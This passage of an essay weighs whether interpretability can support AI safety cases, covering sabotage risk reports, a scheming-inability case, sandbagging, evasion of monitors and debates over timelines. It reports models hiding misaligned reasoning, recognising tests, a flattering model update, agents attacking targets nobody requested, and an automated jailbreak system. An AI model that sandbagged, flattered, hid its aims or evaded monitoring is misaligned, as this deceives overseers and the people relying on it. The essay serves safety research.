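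They had planned to make three largely independent arguments: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it didn't intend to, and that it would be stopped if it tried. Bowman said this did not work. Without monitoring, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". He was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but the company couldn't rule out a rare conversation in which something pushed the model out of its normal character. The monitoring wasn't complete enough to make the third argument compelling. The final report instead makes a few dozen smaller claims and uses them to argue that each of nine routes to catastrophe is unlikely.

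Interpretability seems to have contributed little to this argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sorts the public evidence into seven categories, including capability tests, an alignment audit and observations of deployed models. None of the seven is interpretability, though the audit and the trials on model organisms may have included some. Bowman said that writing the report had shown the team that an interpretability method it had not been prioritising, which he didn't name, could have made part of the case much stronger.

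METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4 was very low. Its main disagreement was about misaligned reasoning that the model never writes down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad aim, or recognising a test, might be simple enough to do without writing anything, and that training could have taught the model to do so. White-box tools might help with this problem, but METR's suggestions for further evidence were about incidents, capabilities, behaviour and monitoring.

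METR also thought Anthropic might have overstated the evidence from its model-organism trials, the auditing games about reward-model biases. METR was not surprised that auditors caught such broad, easily triggered behaviours, and thought their success was weak evidence about whether Anthropic would catch subtler or rarer ones.

METR was less worried by these gaps because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models had given little cause for concern. Neither reason will hold indefinitely, and as models improve, safety cases will have to rely more on evidence about the models' aims.

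Risk reports have since become routine. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers what they should contain and how outsiders should review them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in some places.

### Google DeepMind's scheming-inability case

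Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that does not depend on knowing the model's aims. Phuong and colleagues (2025) argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm inside the company only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans. They tested the model for both abilities and concluded that it was not capable enough to cause such harm.

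*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review that took Stephen Barrett and five colleagues about four person-months. They asked how much more likely the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. The results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that matters, that Gemini lacked such stealth in real use. The reviewers reached the same verdict on the model's awareness of its situation.

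One reason for this verdict was that Google DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. Another was that the tests measured behaviour, while the claim was about what the model can do internally. The reviewers argued that behavioural tests of a black-box model can't, on their own, justify such a high-stakes decision. They asked for more diverse evidence and a clearer treatment of sandbagging, and a white-box check might provide some of both.

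Other objections would apply even if the white-box test for stealth were perfect. For example, the safety case is unsound if severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The update went out through a trusted channel, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it. This was an accident, but a saboteur with the same access could presumably have done similar damage without exceptional stealth.

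The reviewers also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to deploy or had written it only as research. Unless a developer makes this clear, outsiders can't know how much the evidence mattered to the decision.

### The criticism from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI safety researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case without much of the method behind it. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one step in showing this. But AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because its developers looked for problems and found none.

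The criticism applies to most white-box audits, which add another search to those that found nothing. But AI developers can't fully copy aviation. Engineers can calculate how a wing they designed will bend, whereas developers don't design a model's aims, and nobody can calculate them from the weights. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect formal methods to struggle with networks this complex. They cite Sharkey and colleagues' proposal that understanding a model's internals could inform a safety case. Such understanding would provide some of the design knowledge that engineers in other industries already have.

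If Feakins and colleagues are right, white-box tools would help more during development than in a final inspection. For a fault like Claude's language switching, a safety case could record the hazard, its cause in the training data, the change to the training, and the test that followed. A reviewer could then check each step. The developer would have to keep some tools out of training and save them for that test, because a tool that has guided training provides weaker evidence afterwards.

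Reviewers and decision-makers also have to understand what the evidence means. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that people may approve a safety case that none of them really understands, especially when they are short of time and AI systems write the documents. NLA descriptions add to this danger because they read fluently whether or not they are true. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the case. For interpretability, that would mean knowing how often the tool misses the flaw in question and what result would have stopped the release. In 2025, METR similarly asked Anthropic to make clearer which evidence would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently.

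## Whether the field is on track

An interpretability tool that arrives in 2035 can't support the safety case for a model released in 2028. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

### Amodei's argument

His case has four premises:

1. Developers don't know in any detail why a model does what it does, so they can't rule out that it has learned to deceive people or seek power. Testing its behaviour is an unreliable way to find out, rather like asking people whether they are terrorists.
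2. Researchers can build something better, an "MRI for AI" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, as a doctor might with a patient.
3. AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and it would be basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how they work.
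4. Interpretability can still win this race. It would help if more people worked on it and if governments made companies disclose how they test models. Export controls on chips might also give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could spend on getting interpretability ready.

The premise about the scanner is the most doubtful. Amodei based it on recent progress at Anthropic, which had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, traced a small number of circuits by hand, and run an auditing game in which several teams found the planted flaw. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them. He also acknowledged that a complete list of concepts and circuits would still leave a gap between theory and practical value.

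The MRI may also arrive too late. Amodei said he would bet strongly on having it within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. If the country of geniuses arrives in 2027, the MRI will come at least three years later. The 2027 goal must therefore have meant something less than the full MRI. Amodei argues that the race isn't all-or-nothing, because every advance makes a good outcome somewhat more likely.

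### What became of the 2027 goal

Anthropic now publishes its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and the October 19, 2026 version has no target for detecting most model problems. The closest goal, set in February 2026 and still listed in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, was more modest. Anthropic aimed, by October, to use interpretability in its alignment assessments in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had only moderate confidence in this part of the goal, but high confidence in the rest. One difficulty was that white-box work on a new model might not be finished by the release date.

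Anthropic retired the goal in October while it considers which goals are most useful for alignment. In its update, Anthropic reports that interpretability has become an important part of the assessments and that all recent system cards include evidence from it. Anthropic does not say there whether that evidence revealed anything that behavioural tests had missed, which was the point of the goal.

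Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year it has moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is the recent run of real incidents, after which people want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

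Lindsey's reasons make interpretability more necessary without making it more reliable. On published evidence, the field is not on course for Amodei's goal. In AuditBench, the success rate on the best-hidden flaws averaged 22% across all the toolkits, and the white-box tools did no better than chat. The auditor was a small model, and Anthropic may have better unpublished results. The goal would be hard to check in any case, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems, so nobody can tell when a tool has found most of them.

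### Nanda's doubts about high reliability

Amodei's essay prompted Neel Nanda to explain why he had given up a similar hope. Nanda doesn't expect current research, in interpretability or any other area, to produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, and he roughly defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He first presented his argument as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. When he read the essay more closely and saw that Amodei had not explicitly claimed this, he corrected the framing but kept the argument. Amodei wanted developers to use the scan alongside other techniques, so the two differ mainly on how good the scan can get.

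Nanda agrees that a clever enough AI could fake good behaviour, but he complains that people who reject behavioural tests for this reason often don't hold interpretability to the same standard. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2025, he said he wanted a portfolio of methods, and that finding deceptive AI with medium reliability would be incredibly helpful. Wiblin suggested that the reliability might never be more than medium, because even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%, or in the last 1%.

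Researchers can also be wrong about the part they think they understand. Nanda's example is a method from David Bau's group for editing a fact inside a model. The researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and when asked how to get there, it gave train directions to Rome. They seemed to have replaced the old fact. But if someone told such a model "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked which city Barack Obama was born in, it could answer "Rome". The edit had likely added a new fact so strongly that it overrode the old one, which was still there. Nanda thinks the original work was valuable, but the difference between replacing a fact and overriding it matters for safety. A developer who thinks it has deleted a model's knowledge of bioweapons may only have suppressed it, and suppression is much easier to undo.

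In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, Nanda's team gives technical reasons why near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated things. This problem, called superposition, is worse when a concept spans several layers, because a tool that reads one layer captures only part of it. SAEs were the main hope for separating the concepts, but they leave a significant reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away. Self-repair also makes it harder to interpret the experiments that would show what each component does.

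The team's remaining reason is that models now work on long tasks as agents. An attribution graph like the one for Dallas and Austin explains one short answer. An agent may write tens of thousands of tokens, run programs and read the results, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Explaining why an agent deleted a file could mean following a chain of causes through all of that. Better methods might reduce superposition or reconstruction error, but this difficulty will probably grow, since each generation of models takes on longer tasks.

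### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI who was giving his own opinion, defends full reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares the alternatives to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment yields a little information and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and programmers who switch to one often discover that they had been making several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects full reverse-engineering to help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may or may not be scheming.

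Gao also has evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers published a circuit for sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. It contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The newer circuits also pass a slightly harder test, in which the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average value over general training text rather than over sentences from the task.

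The comparison favors the new method, as Gao partly concedes, because his team trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas the earlier researchers had to work with an existing model. Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that models of this kind will become cheap enough to replace ordinary ones. Gao's plan doesn't require that, because he hopes to reach a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and to learn from it how to interpret GPT-2. He also acknowledges that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He is right that this leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but it also shows how little anyone has fully explained.

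A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal makes sense. The commenter argued that no human mind can hold all the detail in a large model, and that even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. If well-supported guesses are good enough, the commenter couldn't see how the ambitious programme differed from the pragmatic one. The commenter still wanted people to pursue most of this work, because it seems more likely than other approaches to apply to very different future systems.

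### The case against the mechanistic programme

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and argue that the field should scale down mechanistic interpretability. They argue that models are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody forecasts by following individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use might fit in a kilobyte, so the explanation has to be about a billion times shorter. An explanation that short leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

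They also think the track record is poor. One popular technique highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the highlights barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values, so the highlights could not have shown much of what the model had learned. In 2023 Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. When the researchers slightly changed the task's format, those components explained the model's performance less well.

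Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent", which was harsh even in May 2025 and is harder to defend after the audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They accept using a model's internals but object to trying to trace its workings piece by piece. They prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change a property such as honesty. Probes and steering vectors work in much the same way, so the successes of those tools count in favour of their position.

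Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the argument from complexity by arguing that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. Goodfire, an interpretability company with a stake in the answer, adds in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that researchers can read every number in a model and repeat any experiment as often as they like. These are real advantages over biology, but while they make experiments easier to run, they don't make the explanations any shorter.

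Potts conceded that he still had no success story for interpretability in safety. When an update made GPT-4o extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a responsible circuit. Potts wrote that he would have been convinced about safety if interpretability had played a meaningful part in the episode. Claude's language switching has since come closer to a success story, because an NLA pointed researchers towards the faulty data, but that fault was minor and a language model could guess its cause.

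### How reliable is reliable enough

People disagree partly because they have different AI systems in mind. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous hidden aim, and its developer fixes every such aim it finds. A tool that catches 70% of them lowers the chance to 3%, and one that catches 99.9% lowers it to 0.01%, so the weaker tool provides most of the possible reduction. For early systems, which people could still contain, a fall from 10% to 3% would be very valuable, and Nanda thinks helping with such systems is enough to justify the field. But 3% would be far too high for a system that nobody could stop once it acted, and he sees no current path to the better tool.

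Both sides could learn from a harder auditing game. If a much stronger auditor, with plenty of time and every white-box tool, still missed most of the best-hidden flaws, Amodei's bet on an MRI for AI by 2035 would look like a bad one. Nanda would have reason to be more hopeful if one tool caught nearly all of a large set of flaws that skilled people had planted to defeat it. The tool would also have to raise few alarms on clean models and work as well on the next generation of models.

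### How much people need to understand

Google DeepMind's team uses the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 to argue that partial understanding can be enough. Although the researchers had a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model, they learned that its perfect score was misleading. The best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts.

Gao's worry applies to the same experiment. He compares using methods that work for unknown reasons to fixing broken software by switching settings until it runs, which leaves you with no idea when it will break again. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the vector suppressed ethical caution as well as suspicion, and a vector that works on Sonnet 4.5 may fail on a model that represents tests differently. Another commenter on his post adds that the more developers rely on a shallow signal, the more they encourage models to evade it,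 and hopes that a deeper understanding would hold up better under that pressure.

Researchers could test this disagreement by predicting failures. Before a new model comes out, one team would study the circuits behind a steering vector in the old model and forecast where the vector will stop working. A second team would forecast this from the vector's past results alone. If the circuits gave clearly better forecasts, the pragmatists would have a practical reason to fund more work like Gao's. If simple vectors and probes kept working for several generations with little adjustment, his analogy with broken software would be much weaker. Hendrycks and Hiscott would need more specific evidence, such as a circuit that revealed a dangerous edge case in a leading model before ordinary testing did.

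A mathematician who commented on Gao's post raised an intermediate possibility, that researchers might find a good explanation for each kind of input but none that covers them all. Those explanations could be enough to audit a model that does one well-defined job. They would be much less useful for a model in a situation nobody has studied, which is the case that most worries people about deception.

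### How long there is

Amodei has not pushed back his forecast. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. His view of how to respond has changed more. In 2025 he wrote that people can't stop AI progress but can steer it. In September 2026 he published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls a real reversal. His reasons were that AI systems are now helping to build their successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. Anthropic has since promised to publish a policy framework for controlling the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it hasn't.

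Two more years would help, but by Amodei's figures they wouldn't be enough. If the "country of geniuses" arrived in 2029 instead of 2027, it would still come a year before the earliest date for the "MRI."

According to Ball, Amodei also wrote that studying the alignment of 2023's models was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, some early interpretability results were never going to apply to later models, and researchers have had less useful working time than the field's age suggests. Gao could answer that biologists learned a lot about human cells from bacteria, though it took decades.

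Which research makes sense depends partly on how much time is available. Google DeepMind's team thinks powerful AI is likely enough within two to five years that it especially values work that pays off by then. One supporter of Gao's programme wants people to call an approach promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. A lasting slowdown in AI progress, or an enforceable international limit on its pace, should make DeepMind's team more patient. For people who take the ten-year view, a key development would be an AI system that does the work of a whole research team. Anthropic considers it plausible that its own systems could do this, or at least speed such work up dramatically, as soon as early 2027. A ten-year programme would then depend on whether AI systems could do most of it.

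### Whether AI will speed up interpretability too

If AI makes all research faster, interpretability benefits as well, but that alone doesn't change whether a good enough interpretability tool arrives before powerful AI. For example, if powerful AI was three years away at the old pace and the tool was six years away, doubling the pace of both would still bring powerful AI first.

| Speed-up of AI capabilities | Speed-up of interpretability | Powerful AI arrives after | Tool arrives after |
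| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 3 years | 6 years |
| 2 times | None | 1.5 years | 6 years |
| 2 times | 2 times | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 2 times | 5 times | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |

If interpretability and capabilities speed up equally, the tool still arrives late, but the dangerous gap shrinks from three years to one and a half. For the tool to arrive first, interpretability has to speed up more than twice as much as capabilities, because it started with twice as far to go.

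The capabilities speed-up has probably begun. Ball reports that Amodei says AI systems across the industry, including at Anthropic, are getting better at building their successors. That isn't enough to tell which row of the table is closest to the truth, because the outcome depends on how large each speed-up is.

Automated safety research has also produced results. Anthropic built agents to study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic also built an automated system to find jailbreaks that get past its filters for biological weapons, and compared it with people who had competed for rewards to do the same. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human competitions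 took weeks to months.

In both cases, researchers can fairly easily check whether an attempt has worked. They can test whether a jailbreak gets past the filter, and they can measure how well the strong model performs after training. Neither result shows that agents can decide which research is worth doing, or notice when a score has stopped measuring what matters.

Interpretability findings are often harder to check. The field has plenty of scores for agents to improve, such as the size of a circuit or the accuracy of a reconstruction, and Goodfire reports promising results from its interpretability agents. But in NLA training, the score rose while most of the specific claims in the descriptions stayed false. A thousand agents improving that score would reach the same result sooner. They might also find something no human would have thought of, and Nanda says he can't predict what a huge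 number of expert AI researchers would do for the field.

The most informative experiment would be to give automated researchers a large budget to build an auditing tool, then test the tool on flaws they had not been shown. Pessimists about the race would have good reason to change their minds if the tool found far more of these flaws than the best existing tools, and the next attempt improved on it within months. Optimists should change theirs if the automated researchers' scores kept rising but their tools found no more of the hidden flaws, especially if capabilities kept improving faster.
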